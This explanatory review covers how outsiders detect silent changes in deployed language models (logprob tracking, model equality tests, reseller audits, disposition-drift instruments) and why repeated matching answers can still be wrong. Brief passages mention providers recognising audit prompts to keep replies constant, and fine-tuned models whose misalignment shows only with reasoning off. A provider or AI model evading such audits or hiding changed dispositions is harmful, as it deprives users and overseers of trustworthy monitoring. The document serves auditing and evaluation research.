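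The requests also went through api2d, a reseller, which could have changed the model it supplied or the form of the replies without any action by OpenAI. On June 27, Liu tested the same snapshot through another service, DMXAPI, and the effect returned. In five runs with the original procedure, γ averaged 1.25 and was never zero. Liu's explanation requires either that OpenAI changed a dated snapshot and reversed the change within weeks, or that the two services supplied different versions. The paper describes the DMXAPI test as a replication on the official API, but its limitations section states that nobody attempted one.

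A software fault or a change at the reseller is therefore more likely than an update by OpenAI. GPT-4o's raw replies from June could settle much of the question. If they contain readable verdicts that differ from those in May, the model or how it was served changed. If they are empty or contain error messages, the experiment failed.

### Claude models in the summer of 2026

The evidence of change under a fixed name is better for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) gave the model moral dilemmas in June and August, using a name that Anthropic documents as a fixed snapshot. The study measures how much a verdict depends on the form of the question. For example, a model that says yes to "Do you approve?" should say no to "Do you oppose?".

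With reasoning switched off, the effect of the order of the answer options fell by about half, from −0.176 to −0.091 on a scale from −1 to 1. The inconsistency between approving and opposing was −0.273 in both months. A combined score could easily have hidden the change. The fall by half was measured on only 11 groups of matched questions, but there were similar falls of 41% to 48% in two larger comparisons.

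At the low setting, Claude also went from reasoning before 59% of its answers in June to reasoning before none in August. It began to refuse two dilemmas about veterinary care. Huang found no announcement of these changes and does not claim to know the cause. The changes may have come from the software around the model, which Anthropic's promise of a fixed snapshot does not cover.

The inputs were not quite identical in the two months, which slightly weakens the comparison. Huang sent the questions through a developer program that adds its own text to each request. That text differed between the months only in the date and version number, which the model could see. These differences seem unlikely to account for all the changes.

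Huang also checked three other models over shorter periods, sending each of them 920 identical prompts again after days or weeks, all at temperature 1:

| Model | Time between runs | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Four weeks | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Two weeks | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 to 14 days | 85.6% |

Luna changed about one answer in seven, but its average position on the dilemmas moved by only 0.001 (95% confidence interval −0.024 to 0.026). The individual changes largely canceled out, as one would expect from random variation between runs. Someone who asked Luna one question twice could easily have mistaken a changed answer for drift.

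### Telling drift apart from noise and from changes in the test

A single changed result is very weak evidence that a deployed model has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day, and that the next day's output failed a test for safe encoding. The paper suggests that the provider had silently changed its infrastructure. But a model that passes such a test 90% of the time will pass on one day and fail on the next in 9% of cases (0.9 × 0.1) without any change. Testing more functions makes it more likely that at least one will pass and then fail in this way.

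Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, proposes calibrating a drift test like a laboratory scale. Researchers would first compare two samples from the same unchanged model, which should differ only by noise, and then state the smallest change the test can reliably detect. Kaplan considers the repeated runs by Chen and colleagues the closest published example of the first step, but notes that none of the earlier drift studies, including the one by Kirgis and colleagues, states how small a change it could have detected.

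Even a study that finds no change needs to give an upper limit on the change rate. Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 questions in May and again in June, and every answer stays the same. If the true change rate were 3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no changes (0.97¹⁰⁰). The test can therefore rule out a change rate much above 3%, but it cannot show that the rate is zero.

The grader, rather than the model, may also have changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) checks for this by having the current AI grader rescore a fixed set of answers that people have already labeled. If the scores shift, the grader has changed. The method worked on two real changes: a silent update to the grader's model and a stricter set of grading instructions. A control model, like ChatGPT-4o in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, can also reveal faults elsewhere in the test, provided it goes through the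 same software and supplier.

To detect a changed default, a test needs questions with different right answers, and the researcher has to look at the results for each answer separately. The researcher can then check whether an ability is still there by removing formatting before scoring and trying several prompts. If any prompt restores the old performance, the model still has the ability, but if none does, the ability may be gone or the researcher may not have found the right prompt.

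A model can also change without showing it in its answers. Kaplan fine-tuned a reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, a version trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful answered alignment questions no differently from one trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning off, the model became steadily more misaligned as the harmful share grew. Kaplan changed a small model deliberately, so the effect may differ in commercial systems. But if a provider's low reasoning setting stops producing any reasoning, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.6, differences that the reasoning had masked could appear in the answers.

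The tenant can roughly check for a changed default by asking the opposite question. If the new version answers that the landlord may keep the deposit, the tenant can ask in a new conversation whether the landlord must return it. Two yes answers suggest that the model has become more likely to answer yes in general, so the first answer is poor evidence of a change in how it interprets the law.

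## How outsiders can tell that a model has changed

An outsider without access to a provider's servers can collect answers to the same set of prompts before and after a suspected change. Each system gives its possible answers with certain probabilities, so two sets of answers can differ even if the system hasn't changed. To tell whether those probabilities have changed, the outsider can use a two-sample test, which checks whether the two sets differ more than two samples from one unchanged system would.

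As with the change rate, the comparison needs a baseline for how much the model's answers differ when the model hasn't changed. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, and measured how far apart two sets of answers were, from 0 (the same answers equally often) to 1 (no answers in common). Two halves of one model's answers to a question were typically 0.075 apart, and halves from two different models 0.489. A distance of 0.08 between a model's answers in May and June would therefore be normal for an unchanged model.

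OpenAI's "fingerprint", a label that identifies the configuration behind an answer, can't replace this baseline. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these labels over two months by repeatedly sending the same prompt with the same settings. Each of four dated snapshots returned between 37 and 163 different labels, and no label accounted for more than 19% of a snapshot's replies. The label changes so often that a new one is weak evidence that the answers have changed.

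### Repeating a benchmark

The most obvious test is to run the same set of questions again and compare the scores, as the 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did. Doing this often is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions a project called DailyBench that tested five models four times a day. It cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days.

A score can also fail to show a change from one kind of wrong answer to another. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one served by the company Perplexity and one compressed to 4 bits per weight. Both solved fewer than 10% of a set of programming tasks, but one wrote faulty code and the other wrote nonsense.

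### Comparing sampled texts

Gao and colleagues therefore compare the texts themselves, without marking them right or wrong. Their test takes pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token or character. It averages these counts over pairs of earlier replies, pairs of later replies and mixed pairs with one of each:

MMD = average for earlier pairs + average for later pairs − 2 × average for mixed pairs

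Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares how closely replies match within each period with how closely they match across periods. Suppose two earlier replies match at 10 positions on average, two later replies at 12, and an earlier and a later reply at 9. The MMD is then 10 + 12 − (2 × 9), or 4. If the model hasn't changed, mixed pairs match at about as many positions as the others, so the MMD is close to zero. To learn how large the MMD can get by chance, the researchers compared a model with itself 1,000 times.

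With about ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed models and models that put a hidden watermark in their text, meaning that in a typical case it would detect the change about three times in four. It almost always detected the replacement of one model by another, unless both came from the Llama family.

In summer 2024, the researchers applied the test to 31 endpoints, each one company's service for one model. All of them offered Llama models, whose weights Meta had published, so the researchers could run the originals for comparison. Eleven endpoints differed from the originals. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost less than $1. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test.

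Passing such a test is weak evidence that nothing has changed. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tried three tests on versions of Gemma and Mistral with 8-bit weights, and none detected them reliably. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), classifiers used to distinguish compressed models' texts from the original models' texts were right about half the time, no better than guessing. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applies model equality testing to resellers, warns that a pass does not guarantee that a reseller supplies the right model.

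A new hidden prompt may cause a test to fail even when the model is the same. In *AgentProv* (2026), model equality testing accepted one of nine endpoints on OpenRouter, while a test based on the model's choice of tools accepted seven. Hidden prompts and formatting differences could explain the gap, since they affect the wording of replies more than the choice of tools. The researchers could not check what the endpoints were running.

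### Tracking the log probabilities of one token

Some services return log probabilities (logprobs) with an answer. A logprob is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to a token, so a probability of 40% has a logprob of −0.92. A single reply can include logprobs for up to 20 candidate tokens, which reveal far more about the model than the chosen token alone.

Chauvin and colleagues send the one-letter prompt "x", ask for one token of output, and repeat this several times before and after a possible change. They average each token's logprob within each set and calculate:

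S = (1/n) Σ |ā_i(before) − ā_i(after)|

Here n is the number of tokens that appeared in either set, and ā_i is the average logprob of token i. If a token is missing from a reply's list, the method gives it the lowest logprob in that list.

In the three-token example from the deposit question, suppose the probabilities of "may", "cannot" and "must" change from 40%, 35% and 25% to 30%, 45% and 25%. The logprobs then shift by 0.29, 0.25 and 0, so S, the average shift, is 0.18.

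Logprobs fluctuate even when the model stays the same, because server load affects rounding, so S is rarely exactly zero. A permutation test shows whether it is unusually large:

1. Put all the replies from both sets together, for example ten from before and ten from after.
2. Divide them at random into two groups of ten and calculate S again.
3. Repeat this many times, and count how often the random S is at least as large as the real one.

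If nothing had changed, the dates of the replies would be irrelevant and the real division would look like any of the random ones. If only 1% of the random divisions give an S at least as large as the one from the real division, the p-value is 0.01.

To compare the three methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models. The table gives the cost of testing one model every hour for a year at GPT-4.1 prices. AUC is the chance that a method gives a higher reading when the model has changed than when it has not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

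| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |

Neither logprob tracking nor the benchmark is clearly more accurate overall, because their confidence intervals overlap. The clearest advantage of logprob tracking is its price, about a thousandth of that of model equality testing. It also reliably detected smaller changes. Removing about 0.1% of a model's weights was enough for logprob tracking, whereas the benchmark needed about 6% of the weights to be removed and model equality testing needed half of them.

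### Thirty-seven suspected changes

The low cost allowed the researchers to monitor 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They compared each day's 24 readings with those of the day before. To avoid false alarms, they flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. This happened 37 times, on 29 endpoints from seven providers:

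| Provider | Endpoints | Years of tracking, all endpoints combined | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 189 | 42.8 | 37 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host, partly because most of the endpoints served such models. Assuming that Azure, xAI and OpenAI served only closed models and the rest served only open ones, the open models had about 1.1 suspected changes per year of tracking and the closed ones about 0.3. Companies evidently do change how they run a model even when its weights are public.

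The 19 OpenAI endpoints had no suspected changes in 6.9 years of combined tracking. At the average rate for all providers, they would have had about six. Chance could produce this result even if the true rate were as high as about 0.4 changes a year, and the strict threshold would have missed small changes. The finding covers only models that return logprobs, such as the GPT-4.1 series, and not the ChatGPT product. The method flagged a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure.

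Nobody has confirmed most of these changes. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier cases in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. One change at Chutes was probably trivial, since the tokens' text changed but their probabilities did not.

### Detecting changes from text alone

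Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter returned logprobs when the researchers checked, and many of OpenAI's newer models no longer offer them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, describes a method that needs only the text of the replies. The method looks for prompts for which the two most likely tokens are almost equally probable. At temperature 0, the model sometimes returns one of these tokens and sometimes the other, but a tiny change to the model can make it return the same one every time.

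To find such prompts, the method sends many random ones three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. The researchers then monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. But the method works best at temperature 0, a setting that the main providers have withdrawn from many new models.

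In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model five simple questions, 50 times each. Each question has a fixed set of options, such as letters, numbers or colors, and they compare how often the model gives each option with results from a trusted source. An audit costs between $0.003 and $0.048. In tests with 16 models, the audit usually detected when a reseller had substituted one model for another, although for some models it also flagged a minor change in settings.

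### What a detected change leaves open

Like the other tests in this section, Miao and colleagues' method doesn't show which layer of the system has changed, or whether its answers have become better or worse. S could be the same whether the model had started or stopped giving the correct rule on deposits. A large S on the prompt "x" doesn't even show that any answer about deposits has changed.

A provider could also recognize the test prompts and keep its replies to them constant. Chauvin and colleagues consider this risky for the provider, because inconsistencies elsewhere could expose it. Such evasion is a bigger problem with dishonest resellers than with routine updates.

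### Measuring a change in disposition

Kaplan's instrument, published in October 2026, measures the size and direction of changes in a model's disposition, or its tendency to behave in certain ways, such as refusing harmful requests. Thirty questions test whether the model turns down resources and powers it doesn't need, and another 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question comes in six wordings. A further 35 questions are harmful requests. Another AI model labels the answers, and drift is the change in the percentage of acceptable ones.

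Kaplan ran every version of the test models twice to establish the baseline. On the questions about resources and powers, two runs of the same version typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Most of this noise came from the tested models rather than the AI grader, so adding questions would improve precision more than finding a better grader.

The instrument's resolution is the smallest drift it would detect 80% of the time, which equals 2.8 standard errors. On the questions about resources and powers, this was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on and between 6.5 and 11 points for noisier models. On harmful requests, it was between 11 and 23 points, so a rise in harmful answers from 5% to 10% could go unnoticed. Halving any of these figures would take four times as many questions.

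Kaplan tested the instrument on only two small open models, so we don't know how well it would detect a provider's update to a closed model.

### What providers disclose

Outsiders would need such tests less if providers documented what they serve. In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published the Silent Updates Scorecard, which rates nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21.

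| What the provider offers | Providers |
|---|---|
| Dated or otherwise versioned model names | 9 of 9 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that developers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshots its aliases currently point to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way for outsiders to tie a response to the model it evaluated | 0 of 9 |

The lack of an alias list matters because the model behind an alias can change many times. For example, DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months.

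Seven of the nine providers publish numerical safety results, but outsiders can't confirm that the responses they receive come from the model that was evaluated. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5, for example, gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but developers request a snapshot such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report doesn't identify which snapshot produced the scores. Only Anthropic names the snapshot it tested, and outsiders still have to trust that its servers are running that snapshot.

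One person scored all the providers, and a co-author then checked the evidence. The zero in the last row means a deliberate search for counterexamples found none. Six of the nine providers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it, so some of the outside tests described above might violate those terms.

Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a hash, a code computed from the version's contents that changes if the contents do. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a stronger method called attestation, in which secure hardware signs each response with a key tied to the exact weights and software. Attestation requires the provider's cooperation and equipment that commercial AI services don't yet have at scale.

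### Saved questions for a chat user

The tenant has no logprobs and can't pin a snapshot, but can still make a small before-and-after comparison:

1. Choose up to ten questions with yes-or-no answers, including the ones that matter most.
2. Ask each question five times, each time in a new conversation, with memory and web search off if the product allows it. Save the exact wording, the answers, the date, and the model and settings shown.
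3. After a suspected update, ask each question once with the same wording and settings. If an answer differs from one that was unanimous before, ask that question four more times.

The result to look for is a clean reversal, such as five noes before and five yeses after, which is a larger version of Ning and Li's stable flip. The table shows how often an unchanged model could produce such a reversal by chance in the worst case, when it is equally likely to say yes or no.

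| Answers on each date | One question | At least one of ten questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 2% |

If the chatbot says yes to the deposit question in one run out of ten, getting five yeses on one date and five noes on the other would happen by chance less than once in 80,000 attempts.

The check misses smaller shifts. If an update raised the chance of a yes from 10% to 40%, getting five noes before it and five yeses after it would still be very unlikely. Even if all ten questions keep their answers, the answers to as many as a quarter of the tenant's other questions of the same kind could have changed. If 26% had changed, the chance of all ten staying the same would be about 5% (0.74¹⁰).

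The tenant can also ask a question like Bruckner's, requesting a random number between 1 and 100 in several new conversations. In Bruckner's data, Claude Sonnet 5 usually answered 47, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. A change in the most common number would suggest that the model or its instructions had changed, even if the answers about deposits had not. Bruckner collected these answers through an API with reasoning off, so the most common numbers may be less distinctive in a chat window.

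## What repeated agreement within one model says about correctness

The tenant can use the saved questions to check whether a chatbot's answers have changed, but not whether the original answers were right. A tenant who gets the answer "no" in five new conversations will probably trust it more than a single "no". Two methods for getting more reliable answers from language models also treat agreement as a sign of correctness, and on average both help. But a model can also give the same wrong answer on every run, in which case extra runs only make the mistake more convincing.

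### Voting over several runs

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced a voting method that they call self-consistency:

1. Prompt the model to write out its reasoning before it answers.
2. Generate several replies with random sampling, so that the reasoning varies.
3. Ignore the reasoning and take the answer that appears most often.

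The method assumes that a problem has several routes to its one right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers. In one example, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The question is how far he traveled between the stops. At temperature 0, Google's PaLM 540B subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. Two sampled replies reached the right answer, 25, by different routes. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other worked out that the second stop was at mile 45.

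Taking the most common answer from 40 replies per question raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Five or ten replies usually gave most of the gain. On the same problems, accuracy was higher when a larger share of replies gave the most common answer, so Wang and colleagues suggested treating low agreement as a sign that the model is uncertain.

### Semantic entropy

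Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, extended the idea to answers written as sentences. They aim to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked what the drug sotorasib targets might correctly answer KRAS G12C on one run and incorrectly answer KRAS G12D on another.

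The method samples ten answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. It then calculates how widely the answers spread over the groups:

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

P(c) is the probability of an answer with meaning c. If a service doesn't return probabilities, the share of answers with each meaning can replace them. When all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. A split of seven to three gives 0.61, and ten different meanings give 2.30.

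Semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets. A version that treated every difference in wording as a difference in meaning reached 0.69. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception.

### How accuracy rises with agreement

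Later studies confirm that answers that recur more often across runs are more often right, but the strength of this link varies widely. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 participants in a graduate computer science course ran GPT-4.1 models 50 times per question, producing 265,000 answers. The questions came from the AIME mathematics competition and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness was positive in all 12 comparisons but never above 0.59, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly.

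The correlation was weakest, at 0.20, for the full-size GPT-4.1 on GPQA. At least 80% of its runs agreed on 77% of the questions, and the majority answer was right for 52% of those, compared with 48% of all questions. At the same level of agreement, GPT-4.1 mini was right 72% of the time when prompted to reason step by step.

Ding also ran three newer Claude models ten times each on 48 of the GPQA questions. When at least 80% of a model's runs agreed on an answer, that answer was wrong 20% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 36% for Opus 4.7 and 43% for Haiku 4.5. With so few questions, the ranking of the three models is uncertain.

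Agreement predicted correctness much better in Althoubi (2026), *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. With eight runs per question, it separated right from wrong answers by two Qwen3 models with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 on MATH-500 and 0.81 to 0.89 on four other benchmarks. Agreement probably works better on open-ended mathematics because a wrong answer can be almost any number, so two mistakes seldom match by chance. Mistakes often match when there are only four options, and lucky guesses make agreement even less reliable. Ding's correlations were also higher on AIME than on GPQA for every model.

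Voting across repeated runs can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its chance of a right answer on most questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models on GPQA, with 64 runs per question. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama 3 8B, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for Qwen and 66% for Llama.

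Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question in 30% of runs and one particular wrong answer in 50%. The most common answer across many runs will then almost always be wrong. Voting moves the chance of a right answer on each question toward either 100% or 0%, and for a model that gets only a third of the questions right, it will more often move toward 0%. In Bahuguna's data, average accuracy still rose because voting helped a minority of questions by a larger amount than it hurt others.

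### The ceiling

A vote over many runs measures which answer the model gives most often. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves how quickly it does so. With K independent runs, the vote returns the model's most frequent answer with a probability of at least

1 − (m − 1) × exp(−K γ² / 2)

Here m is the number of possible answers, and γ is the probability of the most frequent answer minus that of the second most frequent. If a model answers "no" 70% of the time and "yes" 30% of the time, γ is 0.4, and the most common answer across 40 runs will be "no" with a probability of at least 96%. This probability is the same whether the correct answer is "no" or "yes".

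An invented example shows what this means for someone who trusts matching answers. Suppose a model's questions fall into three groups:

| Share of questions | What the model does on each run | Five runs match and are right | Five runs match and are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Right 95% of the time | 54.2% | 0% |
| 12% | Gives one particular wrong answer 95% of the time | 0% | 9.3% |
| 18% | Right 40% of the time, with scattered errors | 0.2% | 0% |
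| All questions | | 54.4% | 9.3% |

A single run is right about 74% of the time (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.18 × 0.40). An answer with a probability of 95% comes up five times in a row 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and 77% of the 70% group is 54.2% of all questions. Five matching runs are therefore right 85% of the time (54.4 / (54.4 + 9.3)).

Further matching runs don't make an answer more likely to be right. A sixth or a hundredth matching run shrinks the 70% of questions the model reliably gets right and the 12% it reliably gets wrong in the same proportion, so the share of right answers stays at 70 / (70 + 12), or about 85%. Two matching runs already bring the share close to that limit, which depends only on the sizes of the two groups.

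Voting can still improve the results on the remaining 18% of questions. The right answer appears in 40% of the runs on those questions and the errors are scattered, so a vote over many runs picks the right one. That brings the model's overall accuracy to 88%, but adding more runs doesn't correct the other 12%.

Agreement among runs of one model is weaker evidence of correctness than agreement among independent witnesses. If five such witnesses each had a 74% chance of being right about any yes-or-no question, and all five agreed, they would be right 99.5% of the time. Runs of a model are also independent draws, but they all draw from the same probabilities, so if those probabilities favor a wrong answer, each run is likely to give it.

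*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) studies models that vote on behalf of simulated voters. It proves that a majority vote across runs would become almost error-free if the runs made independent errors, but reports that the errors in its own runs were not independent. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for over 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. Representation errors for the worst-served group of voters were statistically the same with five runs as with one.

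### Errors that come back on every run

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the term "self-consistent error" for a mistake that a model keeps repeating. They asked models science and trivia questions at temperature 0. When an answer was wrong, they generated 15 more answers to the same question at temperature 0.5. They classed the error as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and as inconsistent otherwise.

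The researchers counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Repeating a question therefore exposes a smaller share of a larger model's mistakes.

Semantic entropy separated inconsistent errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 across four models and two sets of questions. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, around or below the 0.5 expected from guessing. This failure follows largely from the definition. All samples of a self-consistent error mean the same thing, so its entropy is close to zero, while right answers sometimes vary and so have higher entropy. The trend with model size is more informative because the definition doesn't determine how common these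 errors are.

Tan and colleagues do not establish the cause, but they suggest widespread misconceptions in the training data or biases from the later, supervised stage of training. A classifier that reads the model's internal activations detected more of these errors, but chatbot users have no access to activations. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes the same problem in models used as judges, which can repeat a biased verdict with almost perfect consistency.

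*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the agreement on wrong answers comes from a model's fixed preference for particular ones. The researchers estimated how often a model chose each wrong answer in other batches of runs, simulated independent votes with those probabilities, and compared the result with the real agreement. For five open models, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. The remainder could reflect differences between batches, because the GPT-4.1 data came from Ding's participants, who wrote their own prompts. Zhang and colleagues regard agreement as evidence of correctness that varies in strength, not as a guarantee.

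If a model has a fixed preference for a wrong answer, repeating the whole vote should produce the same winner. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), which had models plan multi-step workflows, found this with Qwen3.5-9B. In 24 of 25 cases where a wrong plan had won the vote, the same plan won again. Changing the method of generating plans made little difference for Qwen, but with GPT-4o mini the wrong winner was the same in only 5 of 22 cases.

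### Newer models and reasoning

The models Tan and colleagues tested were small by current standards, but newer ones make self-consistent errors too. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested several decision models, which, like Jev, choose among fixed options without writing text, on 1,273 questions. One, Mercury Decide, got 1,085 right on the first run and repeated all of those answers on the second. It also repeated 178 of its 188 wrong answers.

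A matching second answer only raised the chance that Mercury Decide was right from 85.2% to 85.9%. Repeating a question is even less informative with GPT-6 Luna Decisions, which returned exactly the same probabilities in all three runs for every question with usable results.

One might expect the mistakes of reasoning models, with their long chains of working, to vary more. Althoubi found the opposite by running the same Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. The study measures the chance that two wrong answers to a question match:

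C = Σ n_a (n_a − 1) / (n (n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers, and n_a is the number of those that gave answer a. If four of a model's five wrong answers are the same, C is (4 × 3) / (5 × 4), or 0.6. With reasoning on, the average rose in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.65 to 0.77 for the 8-billion-parameter model on GPQA.

Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, cutting the share of questions on which fewer than half the runs were right from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly canceled out, so voting corrected about the same fraction of the remaining errors on MATH-500 in reasoning models as in others. A user of a reasoning model will therefore see fewer wrong answers, but asking again is less likely to expose them.

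*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports more encouraging results for the strongest models. Ku gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from past US law school admission tests and ran each question five times. GPT-5 gave the same answer all five times on 93% of them. Voting across the five runs corrected 18 of the 28 mistakes GPT-5 made on its first run, so Ku's description of leading models' errors as deterministic and resistant to voting is only partly true of GPT-5.

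Looking for signs of confidence within the answers doesn't solve the problem. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting confident runs more heavily, across eight models and five benchmarks, and none was significantly better than a plain vote. Bahuguna looked at runs in which Qwen2.5 7B gave a different answer from its majority answer. In the median case, the model still gave its chosen answer letter at least 700 million times the probability of the next option, because the reasoning before the letter had already settled the choice.

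### How often unanimous answers are right

How often a model is right when its runs agree varies widely with the questions. Several studies from 2026 report this rate or give enough figures to calculate it.

*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) asked models about legal documents twelve times per item. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) presented each question to recent models in eight ways to see whether features such as option order affected the choice. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight candidate answers to each question on several medical tests, including MedQA and the much harder MedXpertQA.

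| Questions | Model | Runs or candidates that agreed | Right when they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school admission test | GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | About 99% or more |
| Legal documents | Claude Sonnet 5 | 12 of 12 | 92% |
| MedQA | Not specified | 8 of 8 | 87% |
| Legal documents | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12 of 12 | 86% |
| Medical multiple choice | Mercury Decide | 2 of 2 | 86% |
| Questions in eight presentations | GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and others | 8 of 8 | 79% to 82% |
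| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4.1 | At least 40 of 50 | 52% |
| MedXpertQA | Not specified | 8 of 8 | 21% |

The number of matching runs has little to do with the order of the table. Two matching answers from Mercury Decide were about as reliable as twelve from Gemini 3.5 Flash. The difficulty of the questions matters far more. GPT-5 gets so few admission test questions wrong that there is little room for repeated errors, whereas unanimous answers on MedXpertQA were wrong almost four times out of five.

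Some of the answers counted as wrong may be right. Ding notes that a minority of GPQA questions appear ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key. Such questions would make repeated errors look more common than they are, but they could hardly explain the failure rate on MedXpertQA.

Position bias can also make a model's answers agree. When Ding shuffled the options for 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority choice was the same answer in every order for only 35% of them. Other errors persist through such changes. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, about one in five answers that were unanimous across different presentations was wrong.

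The tenant doesn't know which row of the table applies to a question about deposits. Five "no" answers may be nearly as reliable as GPT-5's answers on the admission test if the law is simple and widely explained online, but they could be as unreliable as the answers on MedXpertQA if the question depends on an unusual local rule that the model gets wrong.

### Adding evidence instead of runs

New information can help distinguish wrong unanimous answers from right ones, which repeating the question can't do. *Unanimously Wrong* repeated questions that had received unanimous answers, adding retrieved passages that argued against those answers. Depending on the test, 14% to 27% of wrong answers changed, compared with 3% to 6% of right ones. Telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 answers, and irrelevant documents changed 1% of the wrong ones.

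When a model changes its answer, the original answer deserves much more suspicion, since wrong answers were at least 2.5 times as likely to change as right ones. Keeping an answer is much weaker evidence that it is right. Models also kept most of their wrong answers, so an unchanged answer's odds of being right rise by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3. Some models also change their answers too easily. On one test, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 28% of its right answers when shown evidence against them.

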